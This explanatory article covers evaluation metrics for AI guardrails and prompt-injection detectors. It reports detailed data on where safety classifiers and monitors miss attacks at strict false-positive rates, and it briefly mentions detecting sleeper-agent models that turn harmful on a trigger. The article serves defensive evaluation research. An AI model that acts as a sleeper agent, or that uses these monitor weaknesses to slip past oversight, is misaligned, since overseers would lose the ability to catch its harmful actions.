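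*SALLIE* (2026), which detects attacks from a model's internal state, adds up the counts from all its test collections before computing F1, so the largest collections have the most influence. It also publishes the full counts, so readers can undo the pooling. *Case as Judge* (2026), a study of content moderation, reports recall for the class its system recognizes worst. In the invented test, recall for the type of attack detected worst would be 5%, compared with an F1 of 0.94.

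### Fourteen open guard models

*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested 14 freely available classifiers on 79,331 text samples, 54.7% of them unsafe. Some missed up to 75% of the unsafe samples. The table gives five of the results, with the FPR calculated from each model's precision and recall, and adds a row for a classifier that flags everything. MCC, the Matthews correlation coefficient, is 1 for perfect labels and 0 for labels no better than chance.

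| Guard model | Recall | Precision | F1 | MCC | Implied FPR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen Guard | 84.0% | 68.8% | 0.756 | 0.400 | 46% |
| Nemotron Safety | 77.3% | 74.9% | 0.761 | 0.462 | 31% |
| ShieldGemma | 45.5% | 82.2% | 0.586 | 0.364 | 12% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 33.3% | 78.5% | 0.468 | 0.264 | 11% |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 24.9% | 80.7% | 0.380 | 0.235 | 7% |
| Flagging everything | 100% | 54.7% | 0.707 | 0 | 100% |

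GPT-OSS Safeguard, an open model from OpenAI, has the second-highest precision of the 14 models and the second-lowest recall. One chart in the paper implies a precision nearer 59%, but the results by source support the higher figure. Most of that precision comes from the high share of attacks in the test set. By the odds formula, a classifier with the same recall and FPR would raise about 2,900 false alarms for each true alarm at the invented service. The model's F1 is lower because of its misses, as it should be, but eight of the 14 models have an F1 below 0.707, which a classifier would get by flagging everything.

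Harsh and colleagues rank the models by recall instead, because they consider a missed harm worse than a false alarm. Qwen Guard ranks first by this measure, although it flagged nearly half of the safe samples. Its rank also depends on the operating point. Qwen Guard sorts text into safe, controversial and unsafe, and Harsh and colleagues counted controversial as unsafe. Counting controversial text as safe would cut recall from 84% to 47%, raise precision from 69% to 89%, and move the model from first place to tenth.

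The headline figure of 75% needs careful interpretation because nearly three-quarters of the unsafe samples, and all of the safe ones, come from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of ordinary web text that an automatic scorer rated for toxicity. Harsh and colleagues labelled a sample unsafe if its score exceeded 0.5, so much of the test material is borderline. GPT-OSS Safeguard caught only 20% of the unsafe samples from this source, compared with 81% of the harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test of whether models comply with such requests. Its overall recall therefore reflects its performance on rude web text more than on requests for dangerous help.

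The results by source also include an extreme case of misleading precision. The HarmBench portion contains no safe samples, so any flag there is correct. MetaHateBERT, a small hate-speech classifier, caught 2 of the 103 requests in that portion, and its precision is 100%.

Harsh and colleagues repeated the analysis with other toxicity cutoffs. At a cutoff of 0.3, 90.6% of the samples count as unsafe, close to the 90% in the example above. Qwen Guard's recall fell from 84% to 71%, but its F1 rose from 0.756 to 0.819 because almost any flag was now correct. Flagging every sample would have given an F1 of 0.95, and none of the 14 models came near that.

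### Balanced accuracy, F-beta and the Matthews correlation

Researchers have proposed several replacements for plain accuracy and F1. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of benign items that the classifier passes. Opitz, who calls it macro recall, shows that it equals the accuracy a classifier would have if both classes were equally common. F-beta generalizes F1 by letting the tester give recall more importance than precision:

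F-beta = (1 + β²) × true positives / [(1 + β²) × true positives + β² × misses + false positives]

Setting β to 1 gives F1, and F2 is a common choice when misses are the main worry. The Matthews correlation coefficient is the correlation between the true labels and the classifier's flags. With TP, TN, FP and FN for the four cells of the table, it is

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

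Here is how all the measures come out for the invented service's one classifier, on real traffic and on the balanced test of 2,000 items:

| Measure | Traffic, loose | Traffic, strict | Balanced, loose | Balanced, strict |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Accuracy | 0.990 | 0.9999 | 0.945 | 0.525 |
| Precision | 0.009 | 0.333 | 0.989 | 0.9998 |
| F1, attack class | 0.018 | 0.087 | 0.942 | 0.095 |
| F2, attack class | 0.043 | 0.060 | 0.916 | 0.062 |
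| Macro F1 | 0.506 | 0.543 | 0.945 | 0.387 |
| Class-weighted F1 | 0.995 | 0.9999 | 0.945 | 0.387 |
| MCC | 0.089 | 0.129 | 0.894 | 0.160 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.945 | 0.525 | 0.945 | 0.525 |

On real traffic, every measure except balanced accuracy is higher at the strict threshold, but on the balanced test, every measure except precision is higher at the loose one. The classifier and its two thresholds are the same in both cases, so a developer could justify either threshold by choosing the proportion of attacks in the test.

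Harsh and colleagues recommend the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) for unbalanced data because it uses all four cells of the confusion matrix, but it still favours the strict threshold here. When attacks are very rare, MCC is close to the square root of precision × (recall − FPR). Moving from the loose to the strict threshold multiplies precision by 37 and divides recall by only 18, so MCC rises.

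F2 is also higher at the strict threshold, though by a smaller margin than F1. The order reverses once β exceeds about 2.4, so an operator who used F3 would choose the loose threshold and catch 900 attacks instead of 50. The operator can't choose sensibly between F2 and F3 without knowing how much harm a missed attack does.

Balanced accuracy doesn't depend on the base rate, and a guardrail that flags nothing or everything scores only 0.5. But it gives equal weight to one percentage point of recall and one percentage point of FPR, which on the invented service's traffic are 10 attacks and 99,990 benign requests. A third threshold with 99% recall and a 9% FPR would score 0.950, slightly better than the loose threshold's 0.945, but it would catch only 90 more attacks a day while raising about 800,000 more false alarms.

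### The case for F1

F1's defenders are right that it improves on accuracy. *CHILLGuard* (2026), which introduces a guardrail for Chinese, uses F1 because accuracy can mislead on unbalanced safety data. *On the Bayes-optimality of F-measure maximizers* (2013) likewise credits it with balancing the rare and common classes better than the error rate does. On the invented service's traffic, accuracy at the strict threshold is 99.99% but attack-class F1 is 0.087, which is low enough to make a reader question the guardrail. F1 also doesn't require the tester to decide how much weight to give each kind of error, and it lets readers compare many products in one column.

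Many commercial guardrails return only a verdict, so a tester can't vary the threshold or draw a curve. *Poly-Guard* (2025) gives this as a reason to use F1. However, recall and FPR also require only verdicts, and *Poly-Guard* reports both alongside F1.

F1 scores are best compared when every product faces the same test, and they mean little across different tests. Llama Guard 4 has an F1 of 0.47 in Harsh and colleagues' benchmark and 0.67 on the prompts in *TRACE*. In Chang and colleagues' study, its class-weighted F1 is 0.84. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety*, found that the guardrail ShieldAgent scored 0.83 on one benchmark and 0.18 on another. Their headline result is nonetheless an average F1 gain of 22% across several benchmarks. Christen and colleagues relay the objection that an average of F1 scores isn't a proportion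 of anything, whereas an average of recalls is.

F1 doesn't require anyone to set costs, but this is a weaker advantage than it seems, because F1 trades false alarms against missed attacks at a rate that changes with the test. *What the F-measure doesn't measure* (Powers, 2015) considers F1 unsuitable for most uses. *Evaluation* (2020) lists three faults that F1 shares with precision and recall: they ignore how well a classifier handles negative examples, depend on the data's base rate, and don't account for what chance would achieve. The second fault applies only to precision and F1, because recall doesn't depend on the base rate.

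Christen and colleagues take a milder view and would allow F1 where errors on one class don't matter, but only if precision and recall are reported with it. Guardrails rarely meet the first condition, because wrongly blocking a customer and missing an attack both matter.

Two models can get nearly the same F1 on the same test while making very different errors. On R-Judge, OpenAI's o3-mini flagged 3% of the safe runs as unsafe and caught about 55% of the unsafe ones, for an F1 of 0.702. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 96% of the safe runs as unsafe and caught nearly all of the unsafe ones, and its F1 also works out to about 0.70.

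## What ROC and precision-recall curves show and hide

Accuracy, precision and F1 each describe a classifier at a single threshold, so a developer can change them by moving the threshold. A curve shows performance at every threshold. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the FPR, and the precision-recall curve plots precision against recall. Developers often summarize a curve by the area under it, called AUROC for the ROC curve and AUPRC for the precision-recall curve. Moving the threshold doesn't change either area, so neither area measures how well the classifier performs at the threshold a service uses.

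### Drawing the curves

Suppose a classifier scores nine prompts, four of them attacks. To draw either curve, a tester sorts the prompts by score and lowers the threshold past them one at a time:

| Threshold | Newly flagged item | Recall | FPR | Precision |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.96 | Attack | 25% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.88 | Benign | 25% | 20% | 50% |
| 0.81 | Attack | 50% | 20% | 67% |
| 0.67 | Attack | 75% | 20% | 75% |
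| 0.52 | Benign | 75% | 40% | 60% |
| 0.40 | Benign | 75% | 60% | 50% |
| 0.31 | Attack | 100% | 60% | 57% |
| 0.15 | Benign | 100% | 80% | 50% |
| 0.04 | Benign | 100% | 100% | 44% |

The ROC curve starts at the bottom left, where the classifier flags nothing. Each attack moves it up by a quarter and each benign prompt moves it right by a fifth, until it reaches the top right. The precision-recall curve uses the same rows but can go down as well as up. Random scores would give a diagonal ROC curve and a flat precision-recall curve at the base rate, which is 44% here.

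The AUROC is the total area of the vertical strips under the ROC curve. Each benign prompt contributes a strip one fifth wide and as tall as the recall at that point, so the area is (0.25 + 0.75 + 0.75 + 1 + 1) / 5 = 0.75. A common way to calculate AUPRC is to average the precision at each attack, which gives (1 + 0.67 + 0.75 + 0.57) / 4, coincidentally also about 0.75.

Software that joins precision-recall points with straight lines can greatly overestimate the area under the curve (AUPRC). *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves* (Davis and Goadrich, 2006) gives an example with 433 positives and 56,164 negatives, in which the only measured point between the curve's two ends has 2% recall and 100% precision. Straight lines give an AUPRC of 0.50, whereas the correct interpolation gives 0.031.

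### What AUROC measures

In the nine-prompt example, the height of each strip is the share of attacks that score higher than one benign prompt. The strips' areas add up to the share of attack-benign pairs in which the attack scores higher, which is 15 of 20, or 0.75. A tie counts as half a pair. With unlimited data, this sum becomes the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random benign prompt.

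This probability doesn't depend on the base rate, because each comparison uses one attack and one benign prompt. If each benign prompt in the list appeared 100 times, the attack would rank higher in 1,500 of 2,000 pairs and AUROC would still be 0.75. Average precision would fall to 0.27, and nearly all of that would come from the one attack at the top of the list.

The invented service has two known operating points. Straight lines from the bottom left through the strict and loose thresholds to the top right enclose an area of 0.945. The operator could reach any point on those lines by choosing between neighbouring thresholds at random, and ROC curves usually bow above such lines, so the classifier's AUROC is probably at least 0.945. (If the curve sagged below the lines, the AUROC could be as low as 0.89.)

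This classifier catches 5% of attacks at the strict threshold, despite its high AUROC of 0.945. The strict threshold's FPR is about 0.001%, and all FPRs below 0.1% occupy just a thousandth of the ROC curve's horizontal axis. Raising recall from zero to 100% at every FPR in that range would add only 0.001 to AUROC. Half of the axis covers FPRs above 50%, where the service would flag at least five million legitimate requests a day.

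### Equal areas and unequal recall

Two classifiers can have the same AUROC and differ enormously at the FPRs that matter. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, simulated such a pair. One has "poor early retrieval": its benign scores spread evenly from 0 to 1 and its attack scores bunch near 1, so many benign items share the top of the ranking with the attacks. The other has "good early retrieval": its attack scores spread evenly and its benign scores bunch near 0, which leaves the top almost entirely to attacks. Their score distributions give these curves:

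poor early retrieval: recall = 1 − (1 − FPR)^4

good early retrieval: recall = FPR^(1/4)

Both areas are 4/5, or 0.8. Replacing the 4 with 19 gives two classifiers with an AUROC of 0.95, and replacing it with 99 gives two with 0.99:

| AUROC of both | Recall at 0.1% FPR, poor early retrieval | Recall at 0.1% FPR, good early retrieval |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.80 | 0.4% | 17.8% |
| 0.95 | 1.9% | 69.5% |
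| 0.99 | 9.4% | 93.3% |

On the invented service, an FPR of 0.1% means about 10,000 false alarms a day. At that rate, one of the classifiers with an AUROC of 0.95 would catch 19 attacks and the other would catch 695. The first matches the second's AUROC because it catches more attacks at high FPRs. In Saito and Rehmsmeier's original pair, the first catches 94% of attacks at an FPR of 50%, while the second catches 84%, and that advantage counts fully toward the first one's AUROC.

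### Logarithmic axes, error tradeoff plots and partial area

A logarithmic axis gives each power of ten the same width. If it runs from an FPR of 0.001% to 100%, the range below 0.1% fills two-fifths of the plot instead of the thousandth it fills on a linear axis, and the difference between the two classifiers above is obvious. A logarithmic axis can't show an FPR of zero, so a tester has to say where it starts.

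Speech researchers Martin, Doddington and colleagues observed in *The DET Curve in Assessment of Detection Task Performance* (1997) that the curves of good systems bunch together in one corner of an ordinary ROC plot. Their detection error tradeoff (DET) plot spreads the curves out by showing the miss rate against the FPR on stretched axes. Each rate is placed at the number of standard deviations from the mean that leaves that share of a normal distribution in one tail, which is 2.33 for a rate of 1%, 3.09 for 0.1% and 4.26 for 0.001%. If the scores for both classes are normally distributed, the plot is a straight line.

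Martin and colleagues also required each team to submit yes-or-no decisions along with its scores. They marked the resulting operating point on the curve, and the point with the lowest weighted error, so a reader could see how well the team had set its threshold. Their plots did not show error rates below 0.05%, which suited speaker recognition but would leave out the invented service's strict threshold.

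Testers who want a single number can use partial area, which is the area under the ROC curve up to a chosen FPR limit, written here as β. A perfect classifier scores β and random guessing scores β²/2. The statistician McClish proposed a rescaling, which the software package *pROC* offers, that restores the familiar range from 0.5 for chance to 1 for perfection:

standardized partial area = ½ × [1 + (partial area − β²/2) / (β − β²/2)]

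With a limit of 0.1%, the two classifiers that share an AUROC of 0.95 score 0.50 and 0.83.

The choice of limit is a judgment, and a different limit may reverse the ranking of two classifiers whose curves cross. Averaging over a range can also give a different result from testing at the end of that range. *A new concordant partial AUC and partial c statistic for imbalanced data* (2020) describes McClish's comparison of CT scan readings made with and without the patient's history. The two sets of readings differed significantly at an FPR of exactly 10%, but not over the range from 0 to 10%.

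### The argument for precision-recall curves

Many researchers recommend switching to precision-recall curves when one class is rare. Davis and Goadrich point out that when negatives vastly outnumber positives, a large change in the number of false alarms makes only a small change in the FPR, so the ROC curve barely moves. On the invented service, going from 100 false alarms a day to 10,000 moves the point right by about a thousandth of the axis. Precision compares false alarms with true alarms instead of with the many correct passes, so the same change is easy to see on a precision-recall curve. In their cancer detection example, two algorithms looked close to perfect on the ROC plot, but the precision-recall plot showed that they had much room for improvement and that one was clearly better.

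Saito and Rehmsmeier think readers tend to misjudge what a low FPR means when negatives are common. Their classifier with poor early retrieval catches half the positives at an FPR of 16%. When the classes are the same size, about 76% of its flags are correct. When there are ten negatives for each positive, about 24% are correct, but the point on the ROC plot does not move.

They then re-examined tools that search a worm's genome for microRNA genes, using 111 positives and 13,444 negatives. RNAmicro had the highest AUROC (0.886) but an AUPRC of only 0.054. MiRFinder had a lower AUROC (0.772) but about twice the AUPRC (0.106). In their literature survey, 22 of the 33 studies with large unbalanced data sets used ROC analysis and four used precision-recall.

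These premises are sound, but they show only that a precision-recall curve makes the effect of false alarms easier to see, which a logarithmic axis also does to some extent. People often conclude that the curve also contains more information than the ROC curve about how well the classifier ranks requests, but it doesn't. Davis and Goadrich proved that on a fixed data set, each point on one curve corresponds to exactly one point on the other, as long as recall isn't zero. They also proved that if one classifier's ROC curve is nowhere below another's, the same is true of its precision-recall curve, and vice versa. Anyone who knows the base rate can convert either curve into the other.

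AUROC and AUPRC can rank two classifiers differently only when the classifiers' curves cross. Davis and Goadrich construct such a case with 20 positives and 2,000 negatives. One classifier has an AUROC of 0.813 and an AUPRC of 0.514, because it ranks over half of the positives very highly. The other has a higher AUROC, 0.875, but an AUPRC of only 0.038. The choice between them depends on which part of the ranking matters. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, argue that the usual argument against ROC curves rests on a misinterpretation of the difference between the two plots.

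### Which ranking mistakes each area rewards

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, set out to refute the claim that AUPRC is the better measure whenever positives are rare. They first write both areas in the same form. Set the threshold at the score of a random attack, and note the FPR there. Then

AUROC = 1 − average of FPR

AUPRC = 1 − (share of benign items) × average of [FPR / share of all items flagged]

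The areas under the ROC and precision-recall curves can both be calculated from an average, over the attacks, of the false positive rate when the threshold is set at each attack's score. The main difference is that the precision-recall formula first divides each rate by the share of all items flagged at that threshold. Few items are flagged near the top of the ranking, so this division gives false alarms there much more weight.

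McDermott and colleagues define a mistake as a benign item ranked immediately above an attack. They prove that swapping the two raises AUROC by the same amount for every mistake, but raises AUPRC more for mistakes at higher scores. The list of nine prompts contains two such mistakes. Swapping the prompts scored 0.88 and 0.81 raises AUROC by 0.05 and average precision by 0.083. Swapping those scored 0.40 and 0.31 also raises AUROC by 0.05, but average precision by only 0.024.

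McDermott and colleagues' theorem says that, for every ranking, fixing a higher-ranked mistake raises AUPRC more than fixing a lower-ranked one, but this rule has exceptions. Suppose a classifier ranks five benign items highest, followed by five attacks, one benign item and one last attack. Swapping the fifth benign item with the attack just below it raises average precision by 0.006, while swapping the last two items raises it by 0.008. The rule can fail when benign items fill the top of the ranking, as they might if a guardrail gives its highest scores to harmless questions about computer security. It holds when precision falls steadily as the threshold drops, which is the more usual pattern.

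The extra weight AUPRC gives to high scores can disadvantage groups with fewer positives. McDermott and colleagues prove that if positives become rare enough in one group, and the classifier's scores for that group equal the true probabilities, the fix that most improves AUPRC will almost certainly involve only members of the other group. They also simulated two groups with base rates of 5% and 1%, repeatedly making whichever correction most improved either AUROC or AUPRC. Choosing by AUROC improved both groups about equally, while choosing by AUPRC favoured the group with more positives. In a more realistic version, where each step shuffled the whole ranking slightly, choosing by AUPRC lowered the AUROC of the group with fewer positives. Each group had only 100 or 200 items, so the group with the 1% base rate had only one or two positives.

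The evidence from real data is weaker. McDermott and colleagues trained models on four public data sets and compared groups by sex and by race. Results were mixed where the groups had similar base rates. AUPRC's bias toward the group with more positives grew with the difference in base rates (rank correlation 0.905), but the correlation comes from eight comparisons and the effects were mild.

For a guardrail, the groups could be languages or types of attack. If attacks are 1 in 1,000 among English prompts and 1 in 100,000 among Welsh ones, a developer who picks the version with the highest AUPRC may be picking the one that works best in English.

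McDermott and colleagues also searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that made the claim about AUPRC. Of these, 167 cited nothing in support, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make the claim. The most common citation was to Davis and Goadrich, who recommend the precision-recall curve for unbalanced data but never say that the area under it is the better measure. *VAE-Inf* (2026), which introduces a method for classifying rare cases, still makes the claim and cites Saito and Rehmsmeier for it.

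One recommendation is to use AUROC when nobody knows how the model will be used or when missed cases are especially harmful, and AUPRC when false alarms are the bigger problem and fairness between groups isn't a concern. The argument for AUROC when missed cases are harmful is that an operator worried about them will set a low threshold, so mistakes at low scores matter most. This works for cancer screening but not for a guardrail facing rare attacks, where missed attacks are harmful but a low threshold would produce too many false alarms. Raising an attack's score above another million benign requests increases AUROC by the same amount wherever the attack started in the ranking. If the service can tolerate an FPR of at most 1%, the change helps only when it lifts the attack above about 99% of benign requests.

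AUPRC has the opposite fault, because it can give too much weight to the most suspicious requests. Suppose the invented service uses its classifier only to decide which requests go to a second, more thorough classifier. Moving from the strict threshold to the loose one raises the number of attacks sent on from 50 to 900, but the part of the curve between those thresholds contributes only about 0.01 to AUPRC, if straight lines join the points on the ROC curve. The 50 attacks caught at the strict threshold, all among the 150 most suspicious requests, contribute about 0.017.

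McDermott and colleagues dismiss the complaint that AUROC is misleadingly high on unbalanced data. They say a measure for comparing models should be judged by whether it rewards the right improvements, not by how high the score is. That is reasonable for a researcher choosing between two models. But a customer who sees a single AUROC on a vendor's website has nothing to compare it with, and will probably think 0.99 means the product catches nearly everything.

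*Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), a report on a challenge to detect early cancer in the gullet, accepts that neither the area under the ROC curve nor the area under the precision-recall curve is always preferable. It adds that neither area shows how many false alarms staff would face. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) matches measures to decisions and recommends the two areas only when an operator acts on a limited number of top-ranked cases and that number is uncertain. This condition holds for a review team whose hours vary from day to day, but not for a filter that blocks every request above a fixed score.

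### Changing the base rate of a precision-recall curve

An AUPRC from a balanced test is a poor guide to performance on rare attacks. The two classifiers with an AUROC of 0.95 would have these results:

| Measure | Poor early retrieval | Good early retrieval |
|---|---:|---:|
| AUROC | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| AUPRC, half attacks | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| AUPRC, 1 attack in 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.60 |

On the balanced test, both AUPRCs look excellent and differ only slightly. At the hypothetical service's base rate, one classifier is nearly useless, while the other could support a working product. A developer who chose AUPRC because attacks are rare would lose most of its benefit by measuring it on a balanced test.

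A tester can correct this without a new test by recalculating the precision at each threshold with the odds formula. Recall stays the same, so each point on the curve moves straight up or down. Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, trained a classifier on simulated data and tested it on 5,000 positives and 5,000 negatives. He used those results to predict the curve for a test with only 500 positives, and the prediction closely matched the measured curve. Siblini and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, propose converting every published score to one agreed base rate, which would make results from different tests easier to compare.

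Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020), in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*, show that converting the curve can also change which classifier scores higher. The AUPRC ranking of their two example classifiers reverses as the base rate changes, so a developer could choose a test base rate that favours its own product. They suggest plotting AUPRC against the base rate instead of reporting one value, and they plot precision the same way for a single operating point.

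Some testers throw away attacks until the test has the same base rate as real traffic. Brabec and colleagues advise against this because it leaves too few attacks to measure recall well. They recommend using a test large enough to measure recall and FPR accurately, then calculating precision at the real base rate from those two rates. They prove that the error in precision, at any base rate, is at most the larger of the relative errors in recall and FPR. The actual error can be much smaller. For example, if the true FPR were half the measured one and recall were exact, precision would be off by at most about 17 percentage points.

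A precision-recall curve redrawn for a different base rate is still unreliable if the test set is small. Suppose a guardrail catches 90% of attacks and flags none of 1,000 benign prompts. Its calculated precision is 100% at any base rate. If it had flagged one benign prompt, its calculated precision at 1 attack in 10,000 prompts would be 8%.

### Detectors of misaligned models

Researchers detecting misbehaviour by AI models face the same choice of measures. *PSA*, a post on the forum LessWrong, responds to an Anthropic blog post about detecting "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger makes them act harmfully. Two of Anthropic's graphs showed classifiers with AUROCs of about 99%, and a third showed a range of 97% to 99%. Because the values were so close, Anthropic also enlarged the part of the ROC curve with FPRs from 0 to 5%. *PSA* praises the enlargement but notes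 that readers still couldn't work out recall at an FPR of 0.1%. It asks researchers to report recall at FPRs of 0.1%, 1% and 5%, and to plot ROC curves with logarithmic scales on both axes.

The post takes its argument from research on privacy attacks, which try to extract secrets about the people in a data set. An attack that identifies a secret with certainty for one person in 1,000 and guesses for the rest is a serious breach, but its AUROC is about 0.5005, the same as that of a harmless attack that does very slightly better than chance for everybody. The comparison only partly carries over to safety classifiers. A low FPR matters in both cases, but a guardrail also needs high recall, because a privacy attacker succeeds by identifying a few people's secrets with certainty, whereas a guardrail that catches one attack in 1,000 has failed.

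One respondent agreed that the field needed better standard measures for rare but serious events, and included Anthropic's main plot redrawn on logarithmic axes and a table of recall at the suggested FPRs. Another question in the post was whether anyone outside privacy research already reported results this way. Speech researchers had been doing something similar since the 1990s, using DET plots that marked each team's chosen operating point.

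## Recall at a fixed low false positive rate

Recall at a fixed false positive rate describes a classifier at one usable operating point. The tester decides what share of benign items the classifier may flag, sets the threshold to match, and measures the share of attacks it catches. The area under a curve, by contrast, averages over thresholds that no service would use.

### Calculating it

The tester needs a set of attacks, a set of *n* benign items and a target FPR, written here as α:

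allowed false alarms *k* = α × *n*, rounded down

threshold = just above the (*k* + 1)th highest benign score

recall at FPR α = attacks that score at or above the threshold / all attacks

With 10,000 benign requests and a target of 1%, the classifier may flag 100 of them, so the threshold goes just above the 101st highest score. This is roughly the 99th percentile of the benign scores and doesn't depend on the attacks. For the invented service's classifier, recall would be 90% at an FPR of 1% and 5% at 0.001%.

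Recall and the FPR don't depend on the base rate, so testing on a balanced set doesn't distort them. Recall at a fixed FPR also doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, so a tester could use it to compare Shire and Kim's five versions of one detector, even though their thresholds are very different.

### From privacy attacks to prompt injections

Computer security researchers have designed for low FPRs since at least Axelsson's time. In machine learning, much of the recent interest comes from work on membership inference, in which an attacker tries to tell whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, objected to judging these attacks by accuracy and AUROC. They tested a simple attack on an image classifier, guessing "member" whenever the classifier's error on an image was low. The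 attack was 60% accurate on a balanced test, where random guessing would be 50% accurate. On the 1% of images with the lowest error, where the attack was most confident, it was right only 48% of the time. It was good at recognizing images that were not in the training data, but at an FPR of 0.1% its recall was 0%.

Carlini and colleagues recommended reporting recall at a false positive rate such as 0.1% or 0.001%, always alongside the full ROC curve on logarithmic axes. They preferred this to precision because evaluators usually don't know what share of the candidates are members of the training set.

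Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025), in *PromptShield*, brought the measure to prompt-injection detection, and gave the base rate as their reason. They built a test of about 24,000 items, ran existing detectors on it, and trained their own, also called PromptShield, in several sizes. Some of their results:

| Detector | AUROC | Recall at 1% FPR | at 0.5% | at 0.1% | at 0.05% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
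| PromptGuard (Meta) | 0.874 | 12.8% | 12.4% | 9.4% | 1.5% |
| InjecGuard | 0.765 | 20.4% | 16.3% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.705 | 2.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% | none |
| PromptShield, small | 0.976 | 43.2% | 40.5% | 31.5% | none |
| PromptShield, large | 0.998 | 94.8% | 87.8% | 65.3% | 47.5% |

"None" means that no usable threshold gave the required FPR. The large model has a nearly perfect AUROC, but it misses a third of the attacks at an FPR of 0.1% and more than half at 0.05%.

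AUROC also ranks PromptGuard well above InjecGuard, although InjecGuard catches more attacks at an FPR of 1%. Jacob and colleagues conclude that InjecGuard is better at low FPRs, but in their own figures PromptGuard catches more attacks at 0.1% and InjecGuard catches more at 0.05%.

At its default threshold of 0.5, PromptGuard caught 22.8% of the attacks and flagged 2.9% of the benign items. Raising the threshold to 0.99988 lowered the false positive rate (FPR) to about 1% and recall to 12.8%. Meta had reported 71% recall at an FPR of 1% on its own tests. Both recall figures can be correct, because tests can differ in difficulty even at the same FPR.

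### Reasoning before the verdict

A change that raises accuracy can lower recall at a strict FPR. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) found this in *Reasoning's Razor* when they let language models reason in writing before classifying a text. For their main safety classifier, they fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3-8B on examples of such reasoning, then ran it with and without reasoning on nine collections of prompts and responses. The score was the probability the model gave to the verdict "Unsafe" rather than "Safe".

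Chegini and colleagues found that average accuracy was 80.6% with reasoning, about four percentage points higher than without it. At the default threshold, recall with reasoning was 76.9% and the false positive rate (FPR) was 15.3%. When they raised the threshold to bring the FPR down to 1%, recall with reasoning fell to 13.8%, compared with 40.0% without reasoning.

Reasoning pushed most scores close to 0 or 1, even when they were wrong. In one example, the probability of "Unsafe" for a harmless prompt rose from 9% to 99% as the model wrote its reasoning. Harmless items like this get the highest scores, so a threshold high enough to exclude them also excludes most attacks. On responses from the HarmBench collection, the classifier caught 89% of the harmful ones at the default threshold and none at a false positive rate of 1%.

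The size of the effect varies widely. In models without the fine-tuning, reasoning lowered recall at 1% FPR from 36.1% to 24.1% for Qwen-32B, but only from 31.8% to 29.5% for the original Llama-3-8B. Reasoning didn't improve that Llama model's accuracy either. Chegini and colleagues also tested how well models detect answers that a source document doesn't support. On one collection, CovidQA, reasoning raised QwQ-32B's recall from 26.6% to 70.6%, and averaging the scores with and without reasoning gave 79.2%. Reasoning can therefore raise or lower recall at a strict threshold, and a developer can't tell which from accuracy alone.

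### Which benign items

The threshold depends entirely on the highest-scoring benign items, so a tester can greatly change the result by choosing different ones. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) trained a range of detectors on one pool of prompts and tested them on three other collections. They also ran LLM Guard, an off-the-shelf scanner. The hardest collection paired 339 attacks with 339 hard-benign items, which are harmless prompts containing words that attackers often use. LLM Guard caught none of these attacks at 1% FPR and only one at 5% (a recall of 0.0029). On a larger and more conventional collection, it caught 33.3% of attacks at 5% FPR, more than the in-house detectors that Akinrele and Gowda chose for comparison.

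Several detectors in their tables have good summary scores but poor recall at a low false positive rate (FPR). One, which passes uncertain prompts to a second model, had a macro F1 of 0.846 and an AUROC of 0.913 on prompts like those in its training data, but its recall at 1% FPR was zero in all three repetitions. That test had only 40 benign prompts, so an FPR of 1% allowed no false alarms, and a single high-scoring benign prompt could reduce recall to zero. The small sample can't fully explain the result, because recall was also zero on the conventional collection, which has 1,993 benign prompts. At least 20 of those must have scored at least as high as the top-scoring attack.

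On the hard-benign collection, a simple method based on word frequencies had the best macro F1 (0.81) and an AUROC of 0.923, but caught only 23.2% of attacks at 1% FPR. A fine-tuned DeBERTa model had a lower AUROC (0.878) but caught 35.2% at the same FPR. Akinrele and Gowda repeated the training on three splits of the data, and DeBERTa's recall had a standard deviation of 19 points, so the ranking of these two methods by recall could easily change.

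Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, asked how detectors behave on the text that AI agents actually screen, such as calendar entries and bank records that a software tool returns. Liu replayed the correct tool calls from AgentDojo and τ-bench, two collections of simulated agent tasks, without running a language model. With no attacker present, every output was benign by construction. Liu then planted attacks, replayed the same calls, and labelled an output as injected if it differed from the clean one. The test covered fifteen detectors and two general-purpose language models prompted to act as judges. Four of them did as follows on AgentDojo:

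| Detector | AUROC | Recall, default threshold | FPR, default threshold | Recall at 1% FPR (95% interval) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.82 | 58.6% | 20.0% | 0.5% (0.0–1.2%) |
| PIGuard | 0.83 | 73.1% | 20.0% | 2.1% (0.0–4.4%) |
| Qwen judge | 0.90 | 77.5% | 6.7% | 57.4% (52.5–62.7%) |
| Llama judge | 0.93 | 87.0% | 11.8% | 55.3% (26.6–75.2%) |

At the default thresholds, PIGuard and the Qwen judge catch similar shares of attacks. At 1% FPR, however, PIGuard catches only 2.1% of attacks, because it gives very high scores to some harmless outputs, such as 1.00 for the message "Password updated." Removing the field names from the tool outputs cut PIGuard's FPR at the default threshold from 20.0% to 6.7% with almost no loss of recall, but raised its recall at 1% FPR to only 3.0%.

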